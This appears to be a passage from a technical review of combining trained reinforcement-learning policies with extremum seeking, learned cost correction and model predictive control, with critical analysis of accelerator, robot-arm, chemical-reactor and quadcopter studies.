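The shape of the score matters more. Saxena and colleagues start with a one-variable test, $\dot x=ax+b(t)u$, in which $b(t)$ keeps changing sign and the controller has to maximise $V=e^{-x^2}$. When $b$ changed slowly, a learned policy reached the maximum for a while and then diverged, while extremum seeking reached it and stayed there. But the averaged equation for this score has a pull towards zero proportional to $x\,e^{-x^2}$, which fades far from zero, while the instability $ax$ keeps growing. For any fixed gain, extremum seeking can therefore stabilise the system only if it starts close enough to the peak, a limit that a score of $x^2$ would not have imposed.

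### The accelerator and its supervisor

The accelerator study simulates the first 12 metres of the linear accelerator at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE). Here 22 quadrupole magnets keep a beam of particles inside a pipe. A quadrupole squeezes the beam in one direction and spreads it in the other, so the magnets have to work in combination. The simulator solves the Kapchinskij–Vladimirskij equations for the beam's horizontal and vertical half-widths, $X$ and $Y$, along the pipe:

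$$X''=-\kappa X+\frac{\varepsilon_x^2}{X^3}+\frac{K}{X+Y},\qquad Y''=\kappa Y+\frac{\varepsilon_y^2}{Y^3}+\frac{K}{X+Y}.$$

The primes denote derivatives with respect to distance along the pipe. The $\kappa$ term is the effect of the magnets and has opposite signs in the two directions. The $\varepsilon$ terms come from the spread in the particles' positions and directions, and the $K$ terms come from the electrical repulsion between particles.

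The policy reads the two half-widths and their slopes at 4,000 points, a total of 16,000 numbers, and outputs 22 magnet settings. Saxena and colleagues trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses one network to choose actions and a second, needed only during training, to estimate their value. Training on all the magnets at once often made the equation solver fail, so they started with seven groups of neighbouring magnets, moved on to all 22 with a fixed incoming beam, and then randomised the incoming beam.

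The reward is $R=1/(1+P)$. The penalty $P$ grows when the beam is too wide on average, when its width changes sharply along the pipe, and when the beam reaches the end with the wrong size or shape.

At each step of operation, the controller does the following.

1. The frozen policy reads the beam profile and proposes magnet settings.
2. The supervisor solves the beam equations with those settings and averages each half-width along the pipe.
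3. If the averages are below 70% of the 25.4 mm pipe radius, which is about 17.8 mm, the supervisor applies the policy's settings.
4. Otherwise, extremum seeking changes the settings by a small bounded step, using the reward as its score.

The printed switching rule almost certainly has "or" where it should have "and". It keeps the policy in control if the horizontal *or* the vertical average is below the limit. But according to the surrounding text, the policy hands over when *either* average gets too large, so it should stay in control only while both are below the limit. Under the printed rule, a beam averaging 10 mm horizontally and 25 mm vertically would stay with the policy, although it nearly fills the pipe in one direction.

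Even the corrected rule can miss a beam that hits the wall, because it uses only averages. A beam with a half-width of 12 mm along 95% of the pipe and 26 mm along the rest averages 12.7 mm, so it passes easily even though its wider section doesn't fit in the pipe. A rule based on the largest half-width would detect this, and the supervisor already has the full profile needed to apply it.

Nothing checks extremum seeking after it takes over, either. The Simplex architecture falls back on a controller that engineers have verified, but the fallback here is a search that should improve the reward over many oscillations. The search also weakens as the beam gets worse. Since $R=1/(1+P)$, its pull on the magnets is proportional to $R^2$ for a given slope of the penalty $P$. At a reward of 0.2, the pull is one sixteenth as strong as at 0.8.

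Returning control to the policy is another weak point. Extremum seeking moves each magnet from its present setting, but the policy always computes settings relative to the values at the start of the run. When the supervisor hands control back, the magnets can therefore jump in one step from where the search left them to the policy's settings. Actuator limits cap the settings, but only extremum seeking limits the size of each change. Saxena and colleagues warn that abrupt changes can damage high-energy machines.

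### Results with two disturbed magnets

For the test, Saxena and colleagues stopped the controller from adjusting the first and tenth magnets and made their strengths oscillate around 1.21 and 3.5 tesla per metre, with a period of 100 steps. The amplitude grew from 0.25 to 0.75 tesla per metre between steps 100 and 500. The tenth magnet, normally 176 mm from the ninth, also moved 150 mm farther from it between steps 100 and 200, stayed at that distance until step 300, and returned to its normal position by step 400. The policy had trained with 22 magnets in fixed places and could now adjust only 20.

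The policy alone kept its reward at about 0.8 until about step 160, when the tenth magnet had moved by roughly 100 mm, and then deteriorated. The combined controller switched to extremum seeking and kept the reward well above 0.6 while the magnet was out of place and while it returned. As the disturbance eased, the policy recovered and the controller switched back to it. Saxena and colleagues also ran extremum seeking alone, which did better from the policy's settings than from its usual start, but the combined controller had the highest and steadiest reward over the 500 steps.

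This is decent but thin evidence that the combination can work. The reward curves cover one disturbance schedule in simulation and don't show the spread over repeated runs. A reward of 0.6 still corresponds to a penalty of 0.67, compared with 0.25 at a reward of 0.8, and the reward doesn't include particles lost on the wall.

The test also provides little evidence about model error, because the supervisor's equations are also used to simulate the real beam. Saxena and colleagues do not specify whether the supervisor's copy included the moved magnet. On a real beamline, the copy wouldn't include the change unless somebody had measured it, and the supervisor might then approve settings that suited the old layout. Real accelerators also have few instruments, and their readings are noisy, so an operator would probably need a model just to estimate the 16,000 numbers that the policy takes as input.

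### A supervisor that detects unfamiliar beams

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, from June 2026, replaces the beam equations in the supervisor with a measure of how similar the beam looks to the training data. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike that data.

The detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Saxena and Scheinker generated 700,000 simulated beam profiles by randomly varying the magnets around a setting tuned by an expert. They used 680,000 for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The network compresses each profile to three numbers, $z$, and training pushes these toward a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each direction. A version with two numbers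 reconstructed the profiles less accurately, and its compressed values looked much less Gaussian.

The supervisor then computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a distribution relative to its spread. For a standard Gaussian, this is the ordinary distance from the origin, $d=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2}$. If $d^2$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, extremum seeking takes over.

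To test the detector, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre and compared 128 of the resulting profiles with 8,192 familiar ones. On their plots, the familiar profiles mostly lie at values of about 2 to 4, and profiles from large movements at about 5 to 6. The experiment shows that a large magnet movement visibly changes the compressed numbers, but they give no number for $\tau$. They leave tests of the complete closed-loop controller to future work, so it is still unknown whether switching in response to that change keeps a beam in the pipe.

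The choice of threshold matters because the supervisor makes a decision at every step. If familiar profiles really follow a three-dimensional standard Gaussian, the probability that one lies beyond a distance $r$ is

$$P(d>r)=2\big(1-\Phi(r)\big)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,e^{-r^2/2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard Gaussian. For $r=4$, the two terms are 0.00006 and 0.00107, which add up to about 0.0011. Over 500 steps, the length of the accelerator test, that makes 0.57 expected false alarms.

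| Threshold distance | Chance of a false alarm per step | Expected false alarms in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.000015 | 0.008 |

If the steps were independent, a threshold of 4 would give a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a run. Real beam profiles change gradually, so false alarms would tend to cluster, though the expected number would be the same.

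The plotted values don't fit the Gaussian assumption very well, so a threshold between 4 and 5 may be less safe than it looks on these figures. Only 26% of points from a three-dimensional standard Gaussian lie further than 2 from the centre, yet most of the familiar profiles appear at 2 to 4. The familiar profiles may be more spread out than the assumed Gaussian, which is plausible because training gave a weight of only 0.001 to the term that pulls them towards it. Alternatively, the plots may show squared distances. A plotted value of 4 would then be a distance of 2, and a threshold there would produce about 131 false alarms in 500 steps. Between 11% and 17% of familiar profiles would also lie at least as far out as the disturbed ones. In either case, an engineer should set the threshold from the measured distances of familiar profiles instead of the Gaussian formula.

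A single false alarm does little harm, since extremum seeking takes only a small step, but frequent switching is worse. The averaging result describes progress over many oscillations, so there is no reason to expect improvement from a search that runs for one or two steps at a time, and each return to the policy may reset the magnets. Neither supervisor has a minimum time between switches.

Missed alarms are harder to estimate. The detector was trained on profiles near one expert setting and the policy on a range of incoming beams, so a beam can resemble the training data of one but not the other. A fault could also change the profile in ways the three numbers don't capture. The reconstruction error, which rose as the magnet moved, might reveal such a fault, but the switching rule doesn't use it.

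This supervisor also responds later than the one based on beam equations, because it evaluates the current beam instead of predicting what the policy's next settings would do. But it needs no dynamics model at deployment, so a wrong equation can't affect it directly. It still depends on the simulator that produced its training data.

### Extremum seeking on real accelerators

Extremum seeking itself has run on real accelerators, though without a learned policy. These trials show how the fallback behaves on hardware.

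Leon and colleagues tuned another part of LANSCE, where radio-frequency fields accelerate the beam. They began with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past measurements and uses it to choose the next setting, and later switched to extremum seeking. In simulation with steadily oscillating disturbances, extremum seeking on its own moved the wrong way at first. In its worst 1% of readings, the share of particles reaching the end fell to about 70%, compared with 74% with no adjustment and 75% for the better of the two combined methods. It later recovered and comfortably beat the untouched settings. But because extremum seeking can make things worse at first, it is a poor fallback when the beam is already close to the wall.

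Six runs on the real machine each started from a different model of beam loss. Five models relied on records from the previous week, month or three months, in some cases together with simulation data, and one relied almost entirely on simulation. All six runs ended with losses about 20% to 30% below the starting level, but the models based on older records raised the loss first. With three months of records, the loss peaked at 23% above its starting level before extremum seeking took over at step 50 and brought it down. With one week of records or with simulation data, the peak was only 5% or 6% above the start, which is close to the measurement noise. Each method had just one run, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, this is a rare hardware example of an outdated model making performance worse at deployment and a model-free method correcting it.

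*Design and Operation of a 3-Crystal Multi-Volume Reflection Array for Loss Reduction* (Velotti, Bay and colleagues, 2026) used bounded extremum seeking to keep a set of bent silicon crystals aligned at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The crystals steer protons away from the wires of a device that extracts the beam. The controller adjusts only the crystals' position and angle. In a test in May 2026, the median loss hardly changed with the controller on, but the standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.098 to 0.054. The periods with and without the controller followed one another, so a steadier machine may explain part of the improvement.

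The controller then ran in routine operation from 24 June to 31 August, with one serious failure. Velotti and colleagues had added a rule that enlarges the oscillation when the loss is far from its target. When the beam returned after a stop on 3 July, the controller could not bring the loss below 0.43. The rule therefore increased the oscillation to its maximum, which drove the crystals back and forth between the limits of their range for 5.8 hours.

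Every step in those hours was within its bound. A bound on step size limits how quickly a search can do damage, but it doesn't stop a search that is no longer moving toward the optimum. Velotti and colleagues later added two guards. One trips if the oscillation stays at its maximum without improvement, and the other if the controller keeps proposing positions outside the permitted range. Under the final settings, the first guard can no longer trip, because its threshold is above the largest possible oscillation. The accelerator controller of Saxena and colleagues has no comparable check on its search.

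### The robot arm

On the robot arm, the policy finds the block and gets behind it, because this requires a plan, which a local search like extremum seeking doesn't have. Extremum seeking takes over once the gripper touches the block. The block's response then depends on friction and on where the gripper presses, and these are the conditions most likely to differ from training.

The accelerator study already included a first version of the robot arm experiment. The policy moved a simulated seven-jointed arm to a block, and extremum seeking acted whenever the gripper touched the block. The goal moved around a circle of 10 cm radius, although the policy had trained with stationary goals. The policy alone lost contact with the block. Extremum seeking alone eventually found a way to push it after a long detour, and the combined controller took a more direct route.

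In the later study, Saxena and colleagues made the handover permanent. The policy acts until first contact, and extremum seeking controls the gripper's three directions of movement from then on. If the search loses the block, the policy can't take back control to find it. They propose repeated switching as future work, although their earlier rule already allowed it.

On the table with patches of different friction, the policy alone lost the block. Extremum seeking alone never found a useful direction and pushed the block off the table. The combined controller brought the block to a fixed goal and kept it close to a goal that moved around a 5 cm circle. In a third task, the arm had to pick up a block and follow a goal moving in three dimensions. The policy grasped the block and extremum seeking carried it, following the goal much more closely than the policy did alone.

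All of these results come from simulation, and the evidence consists of individual trajectories. Saxena and colleagues plot the policies' success rates during training but give none for the combined controller over repeated trials. They could have calculated them, since they define success as bringing the block within 5 cm of the goal. That definition would be nearly useless when the goal moves around a circle of 5 cm radius, because a block left at the centre is always 5 cm from the goal. Average tracking error over many random starts would be more informative.

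### Two convergence bounds

The robot study also offers a proof for each of its two stages. Both proofs give a maximum time, but they depend on assumptions that remove much of the difficulty.

For the approach, let $e$ be the vector from the block to the gripper and $\hat e$ its direction. The proof assumes that the policy moves the gripper at velocity

$$\dot p=-k_{RL}\,\hat e+M,\qquad \|M\|<C.$$

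In other words, the gripper heads straight for the block at speed $k_{RL}$, apart from an error smaller than $C$. If the block moves more slowly than $v_{obj}$, the distance shrinks at a rate of at least $k_{RL}-v_{obj}-C$. As long as this is positive, the gripper arrives within

$$T_1=\frac{\|e_0\|}{k_{RL}-v_{obj}-C},$$

where $\|e_0\|$ is the initial distance. For example, with a distance of 0.3 m, a speed of 0.5 m/s, a stationary block and $C=0.2$ m/s, the bound is one second. If $C$ is 0.5 m/s or more, there is no bound.

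The arithmetic is sound, but the first assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since a policy that always heads for the block with a small enough error will reach it. It is harder to show that a trained network behaves this way, especially in unfamiliar conditions, and Saxena and colleagues do not estimate $C$ for theirs.

The assumption also can't hold on every side of the block all the way down to zero distance. The ideal velocity reverses from one side to the other, but a network of this kind gives almost the same output for two nearly identical gripper positions. Very close to the block, the error must therefore be about as large as $k_{RL}$ on at least one side. This undermines the proof's further claim that the gripper, once it reaches a moving block, stays exactly on it. The gripper could still approach successfully from a distance, which is all the handover needs.

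For the pushing stage, the cost is the distance from the block to the goal. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the goal, so averaged extremum seeking pulls the block towards the goal at speed $k\alpha/2$. If friction changes the block's velocity by less than $F$ and the goal moves more slowly than $v_g$, the averaged block reaches the goal within

$$T_2=\frac{\|p_0-g_0\|}{k\alpha/2-F-v_g},$$

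where $p_0$ and $g_0$ are the positions of the block and the goal at first contact. At a high enough frequency, the real block stays within any chosen distance of the averaged one.

This proof is the more useful of the two because it doesn't require a good policy. But it assumes the controller can move the block directly in any direction. A closed gripper can push a block but can't pull it back, so the assumption fails if the block overshoots. It fits the carrying task better, where the gripper holds the block. The averaging theorem of Scheinker and Scheinker also assumes smooth dynamics, but friction jumps at the edge of a patch.

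Saxena and colleagues add that raising $k\alpha$ makes the time arbitrarily short. That holds for the averaged equation, but each movement command to the arm must lie between −1 and 1, so the gripper has a top speed. If the goal moves faster than that, the arm can't keep up, whatever the gains.

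## Correcting a reactor controller trained on recorded data

The accelerator and robot-arm policies were trained in simulators. Chemical plants often lack an accurate simulator but have years of operating records. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains policies on recordings alone, which is offline reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. At deployment, a second network trained on the same recordings predicts a cost for each action, and the controller adjusts the policy's action to lower the predicted cost.

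### The reactor and its recordings

The plant is a simulated one-cubic-metre tank in which a liquid monomer turns into polymer. A chemical called the initiator starts the reaction, which gives off heat, and a cooling jacket carries the heat away. A hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more heat. At about 365 K, only 15 K above the usual operating temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it, which is called thermal runaway.

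Every 30 minutes, the controller changes the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. It observes the temperature, the monomer and polymer concentrations, how far temperature and polymer are from their targets, the change in those distances, and its own current settings. It does not measure the amount of initiator already in the tank, although that amount affects how fast the reaction will go next.

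There are three tasks. Start-up raises the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ while holding the temperature at 350 K. The "grade change down" moves the running reactor to 90 kg/m³ and 355 K to make a different product, and the "grade change up" reverses this.

Durkin and colleagues generated the recordings with proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which are standard in industry and respond to both the current error and the accumulated error. They ran each task 100 times, for 100 hours per run, with controller gains drawn at random from a tenfold range. This gave about 20,000 samples per task. The most cautious controllers did not reach the target within 100 hours, and the most aggressive ones risked runaway in the start-up and the grade change down.

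### Two policies from the same data

Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It does not use the reward, so it copies a bad controller as closely as a good one.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses the recordings to estimate the future reward from each recorded action and the highest future reward that the recorded actions achieve in each state. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving much more weight to those that did well for their state.

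IQL takes this indirect route because the obvious one fails on recorded data. Ordinary Q-learning repeatedly moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including those missing from the recordings. If the estimate for a missing action is far too high, the maximum selects it, and no new trial corrects it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum with a state value $V(s')$, fitted with an asymmetric loss. At the setting Durkin and colleagues use, this loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. $V$ therefore settles near the better recorded outcomes, and the algorithm never has to evaluate an unrecorded action.

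### A predicted cost with a single valley

The cost network is a partially input-convex neural network, a design introduced by Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. Each of its layers computes

$$z_{i+1}=\phi\big(W_z^{(i)}z_i+W_a^{(i)}a+u_i(s)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the output of the previous layer, $a$ is the action, and $u_i(s)$ is an unrestricted function of the state. Two conditions make the final output convex in $a$, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl or runs straight. The weights $W_z$ between hidden layers must be non-negative, and the activation function $\phi$ must be convex and non-decreasing.

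The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, $\phi$ acts on a linear function of the action, so each unit is convex in $a$. The next layer adds these units with non-negative weights, which keeps the sum convex, whereas a negative weight would make a convex unit's term concave. Adding the linear term $W_aa$ doesn't change the curvature, and applying $\phi$ preserves convexity because $\phi$ is convex and non-decreasing. The same argument applies to every later layer. To keep $W_z$ non-negative during training, *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) sets any negative entry to zero after each update.

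The action weights $W_a$ can have either sign. Durkin and colleagues describe all weights on the action path as non-negative. Taken literally, this would be a serious flaw, because the predicted cost could never fall when an action increased, and the correction could only reduce the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. But they also report negative slopes for the coolant temperature, so their network presumably allows negative action weights.

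### The correction step

At each control step, the policy proposes an action $a_0=\pi(s)$. The controller then applies the rule

$$a_{k+1}=a_k-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a_k),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that in some state

$$\hat c=3+\tfrac12(a-2)^2,$$

where $a$ is the change in coolant temperature in kelvins, and that the policy proposes no change. With $\eta=0.3$, two steps go as follows.

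1. At $a_0=0$ the slope is −2, so $a_1=0+0.3\times2=0.6$. The predicted cost falls from 5 to 3.98.
2. At $a_1=0.6$ the slope is −1.4, so $a_2=0.6+0.3\times1.4=1.02$. The predicted cost falls to 3.48.

More steps would bring the action as close to 2 as desired. The published algorithm takes only one step, clips the result to the permitted range and applies it. Half an hour later it starts again from a new proposal.

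Convexity guarantees a lower cost after each step only if the step is small enough, though Durkin and colleagues state the guarantee without this condition. With $\eta=2.5$, the first step in the example would move to $a=5$ and raise the predicted cost to 7.5. In practice, they had to tune the step size because large steps made the reactor overshoot and could make it unstable.

### Results in the three tasks

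The scores below are average total rewards over 100 episodes, scaled for each task so that the worst PI run in the recordings scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
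| IQL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction helps behaviour cloning in every task, most of all in the grade change up. In that task, the cloned policy was slow to restore the polymer concentration. The corrected policy often reached the target within 40 hours, but with some early overshoot.

IQL gains almost nothing from the correction. Durkin and colleagues report an overall average of 92.0 without it and 92.3 with it, but the three corrected scores in their table also average 92.0. The best argument for correcting IQL is that its worst start-up episode improved from 72.7 to 81.1, even though the start-up average fell. That would matter to a plant operator, but the minimum of 100 runs is a single episode and could easily change in another batch.

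The difference between the two policies makes sense because the cost network supplies some information about how well the recorded actions turned out, which behaviour cloning ignores and IQL has already used. An engineer who can train IQL therefore has little reason to expect this correction to improve average performance.

The test reactor also has the same chemistry and cooling as the one that produced the recordings, so these tests don't cover a changed plant. If the cooling jacket became fouled, the policy and the cost network would both be out of date, because both learned from data recorded with a clean jacket.

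### What the cost network predicts

The cost is the sum of two distances from target,

$$c_t=|e_P|+|e_T|,$$

with the polymer error $e_P$ in kg/m³ and the temperature error $e_T$ in kelvins. Durkin and colleagues do not specify whether the network learns to predict this sum for the present step or for the next one, and the answer matters a great deal.

The network's inputs include both errors, so if it predicts the present cost, it only has to add up their sizes, and the action is irrelevant. Any slope with respect to the action would then come from a poor fit or from patterns in how the recorded controllers chose actions. If the network predicts the next cost instead, the slope gives information about the action's effect over the following half hour.

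The reported accuracy doesn't show whether the target is the present cost or the next cost. For the grade change up, an ordinary network without the convexity constraint had an average error of 0.47 and explained 99% of the variance in cost, while the convex network had an average error of 2.20 and explained 73%. The ordinary network's predictions hardly changed with the action. This is expected if the target is the present cost, but it could also happen if the target is the next cost, since the feed takes over five hours to pass through the tank and one action has little effect in 30 minutes.

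The less accurate network nevertheless gave better control. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to its steadier gradients, which is plausible. Still, the two networks' gradients often implied opposite changes to the coolant temperature, and at least one of them must have been wrong each time. They also interpret the convex network's negative slope as meaning that the coolant temperature should be lowered, but under the update rule a negative slope raises it.

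Even if the network predicts the next cost, it isn't a dynamics model, because it outputs a single number instead of the next state. At best, it combines the dynamics and the cost in one function, $\hat c(s,a)\approx c(f(s,a))$. Nobody can recover a predicted temperature from that function, because a reactor 5 K too hot has the same cost as one 5 K too cold. The reactor controller is therefore a borderline case of semi-model-dependent control. It has the right structure, but it lacks a model whose predictions an engineer could compare with the plant's measurements one by one. It also looks at most one step ahead, unlike controllers that plan over several steps.

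### Whether the correction is safe

Because the predicted cost is convex, any local minimum is also a global one, so the descent can't get stuck at a worse one. But the real cost may have its minimum at a different action. Suppose the real cost in the earlier example is $3+\tfrac12(a+1)^2$, so that the best action is to cool by 1 K. The two correction steps then raise the real cost from 3.5 to 4.28 to 5.04, even though each step lowers the predicted cost.

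Errors of this kind are most likely away from the recorded data. If the predicted cost is still falling where the recorded actions end, a network of this type can continue the slope in nearly a straight line and place the minimum at the actuator's limit. The predicted cost is still convex, although no data support it beyond the recorded actions.

The cost also has no term for the runaway temperature. At the beginning of a start-up, the cost is 100, all from missing polymer. A change that added 11 kg/m³ of polymer and overheated the reactor by 10 K would reduce the cost by 1 but leave the reactor only about 5 K from runaway. Durkin and colleagues compare the cost to a Lyapunov function, although they acknowledge that they did not train it as one. The Lyapunov function of the adaptive controllers described earlier is proven never to rise, but this cost is not.

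Durkin and colleagues observe that the corrected behaviour-cloning policy stayed within safe bounds in every run of the grade change up. They also mention improved constraint satisfaction in their conclusion, but they don't support this with a count of violations with and without the correction.

Later experiments from the same research group show that a learned score can badly mislead a controller. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) replaces the policy with a search, at each step, for the action with the highest predicted long-term reward, less a penalty for state-action combinations that look unlike the recordings. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, removed that penalty in a start-up of essentially the same simulated reactor. Four of 15 runs failed, compared with none with the penalty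 in place.

Chan and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. When the controller maximised $\mu$ alone, 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs it drove the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K, and the reactor reached 553 to 568 K. The model explained about 98% of the variance in recorded runs it was not trained on, so a good fit to recorded data did not prevent these failures. When the controller maximised $\mu-3\sigma$ instead, no run failed and the temperature never exceeded 355.7 K.

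This result is limited because Chan and colleagues chose the factor of 3 on the same three noise sequences they used for the final tests, and they did not vary the plant. Their controllers also search the whole range of actions, whereas the convex correction takes one small gradient step and stays close to the policy's proposal. The correction is therefore less exposed to this failure, and the small step probably contributes more to safety than the convexity does.

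A small step helps only if an engineer can choose its size well. With a simulator, the engineer can run the controller and watch for overshoot. With only recorded data, the engineer would have to tune the step size on the live plant or estimate the controller's performance from the recordings. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes such estimation as underexplored in the field.

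### Steering a frozen policy without a dynamics model

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, correct a frozen policy with a second policy instead of a cost. They consider a case in which the objective changes after training but nobody may alter the approved policy, perhaps because any change would require a new safety review. They train a "prior" on the recorded data that proposes actions suited to a stated goal, and combine the two:

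$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,g)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a\mid s,g)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the frozen policy, $\rho$ is the prior, $g$ is the goal, and $\alpha$ sets how much the frozen policy counts. Both give a Gaussian distribution over actions, so the combined action has a simple formula. For one action variable it is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_\pi/\sigma_\pi^2+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_\rho/\sigma_\rho^2}{\alpha/\sigma_\pi^2+(1-\alpha)/\sigma_\rho^2}.$$

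This is an average that gives more weight to the narrower distribution. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, the frozen policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the prior has mean 1. The result is about 0.04 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1. Hossain and colleagues show that the rule gives exactly the same action as a better-known method that penalises departures from the frozen policy with weight $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

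They tested it on simulated running, walking and hopping robots, with four datasets and three goals for each. The best blending rule and setting beat the frozen policy in four of the 12 combinations, roughly tied in five and lost in three. These counts favor the blend because they use the best setting for each combination, chosen after the fact. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the blend beat the frozen policy in two combinations and lost in ten, and its average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen policy.

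Hossain and colleagues put more emphasis on what happens when the prior is bad. With a random prior, the blend scored 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the frozen policy and 164 for a plain average of the two policies. They call this graceful degradation, but the blend did worse in the other tests. It scored 1,110 with an undertrained prior. With a prior whose parameters they had disturbed with noise, it scored 640, less than half the frozen policy's score. The formula gives little weight to a prior with a wide distribution, but it gives a lot of weight to a narrow one even when that prior is wrong.

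Good policies were the hardest to improve. Hossain and colleagues tested nine combinations of robot and goal with data that included expert behaviour. They report in their abstract that blending did harm in all nine at every setting, but their detailed results include two exceptions, both with the hopping robot. In the worst case, with $\alpha=0.9$, the Half-Cheetah robot ran backwards and its return fell from 4,796 to −534. Although this setting nominally favours the policy, a prior with a third of the policy's standard deviation influences the action as much as the policy does. A cloned policy that never solved a maze task before blending also never solved it afterwards. Hossain and colleagues do not yet have a test that an engineer could use to predict which policies can be steered safely.

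One of the methods Hossain and colleagues used for comparison closely resembles the reactor correction. It moves the frozen policy's action one step along the gradient of a learned value function, towards higher predicted reward. It beat the frozen policy in three of the original 12 combinations and fell more than 100 points below it in seven. Hossain and colleagues attribute the poor results to gradients that led away from the recorded actions and towards actions whose value estimates were unreliable. Their value network was not convex, so this was not a direct test of the reactor method, but a convex network's gradient can point away from the data just as easily.

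## Planning at deployment around a trained policy

The reactor correction scored each action by a single predicted cost, at most half an hour ahead. A controller with a dynamics model can instead compare whole sequences of actions, as MPC does. Unlike a safety filter, such a controller tries to improve the policy's action even when that action is already safe.

Training can reduce two weaknesses of MPC. First, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, which is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A trained policy can propose sequences worth checking. Second, MPC does not account for rewards after the horizon, which a trained value function can estimate.

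### What training supplies to the planner

TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, uses both a trained policy and planning. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) describes what the system does at each control step.

1. A network compresses the measured state into a list of numbers, $z_0$, which is the form the learned model works with.
2. The planner draws 512 sequences of $H$ actions. Some come from running the policy inside the model, and the rest come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the plan left over from the previous step.
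3. It runs each sequence through the model and computes a score.
4. It refits the Gaussian to the best sequences and repeats the search several times.
5. It carries out only the first action of the final plan, then starts again from the next measured state.

The score is

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H Q\big(z_H,\pi(z_H)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $Q$ is the learned value of continuing with the policy $\pi$ after the horizon.

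TD-MPC2 looks only three steps ahead. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows why a longer search can fail even with a perfect model. In its example, one of ten actions moves an agent along a chain and the other nine end the attempt. Among 1,000 random three-action sequences, there is a 63% chance that at least one is entirely correct. For ten-action sequences, the chance is one in ten million. A policy that usually proposes the right action would make the search far easier.

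A short horizon makes the score depend heavily on the value function. If the reward is constant and $\gamma=0.99$, the three predicted rewards make up 3% of the score, and the value function supplies the other 97%, including any error it contains. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) also points out that replacing a long horizon with a learned value function moves much of the computation into training.

TD-MPC2 learns its model, value function and policy together, and uses its planner to collect the training data. It therefore uses a model in both training and deployment, as does *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2023), which keeps a planner inside a drone's controller during training and flight.

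### One planning step on top of a model-free policy

In *Rollout Then Optimize*, Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues (2025) start with a quadcopter policy trained with PPO in a simulator and add planning only at deployment, so their controller is semi-model-dependent.

Every 20 milliseconds, the controller uses the quadcopter's equations to simulate the policy 40 steps ahead. It approximates the equations as linear and the cost as quadratic around this path, improves the path with one step of Newton's method, and applies the first command of the improved path. Each step of Newton's method solves a linear approximation to a difficult equation, which roughly squares the error when the estimate is near the solution.

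Ghezzi and colleagues prove that if the policy's commands differ from those of fully optimised MPC by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the cost of the improved path exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore makes this bound a hundred times smaller. But the theorem assumes exact second derivatives and a policy that respects every limit. In the experiment, the controller used approximate second derivatives, for which the quadratic rate no longer holds, and the policy broke the speed limits.

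The results below are averages over three simulated flights along a figure of eight.

| Controller | Tracking cost | Constraint violation | Solver time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.16 ms |
| One Newton step from the policy's path | 0.122 | 0.020 | 1.11 ms |
| One Newton step from the previous plan | 0.119 | 0.024 | 1.00 ms |
| MPC with each approximate problem solved fully | 0.101 | 0 | 1.86 ms |

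The Newton step removed most of the policy's excess cost and 87% of its constraint violation, but the third controller did about as well without the trained policy. In this test, the improvement came from the model, and the policy was an unnecessary starting guess. The policy might matter more after a sudden disturbance that makes the previous plan useless, but the experiment did not include one.

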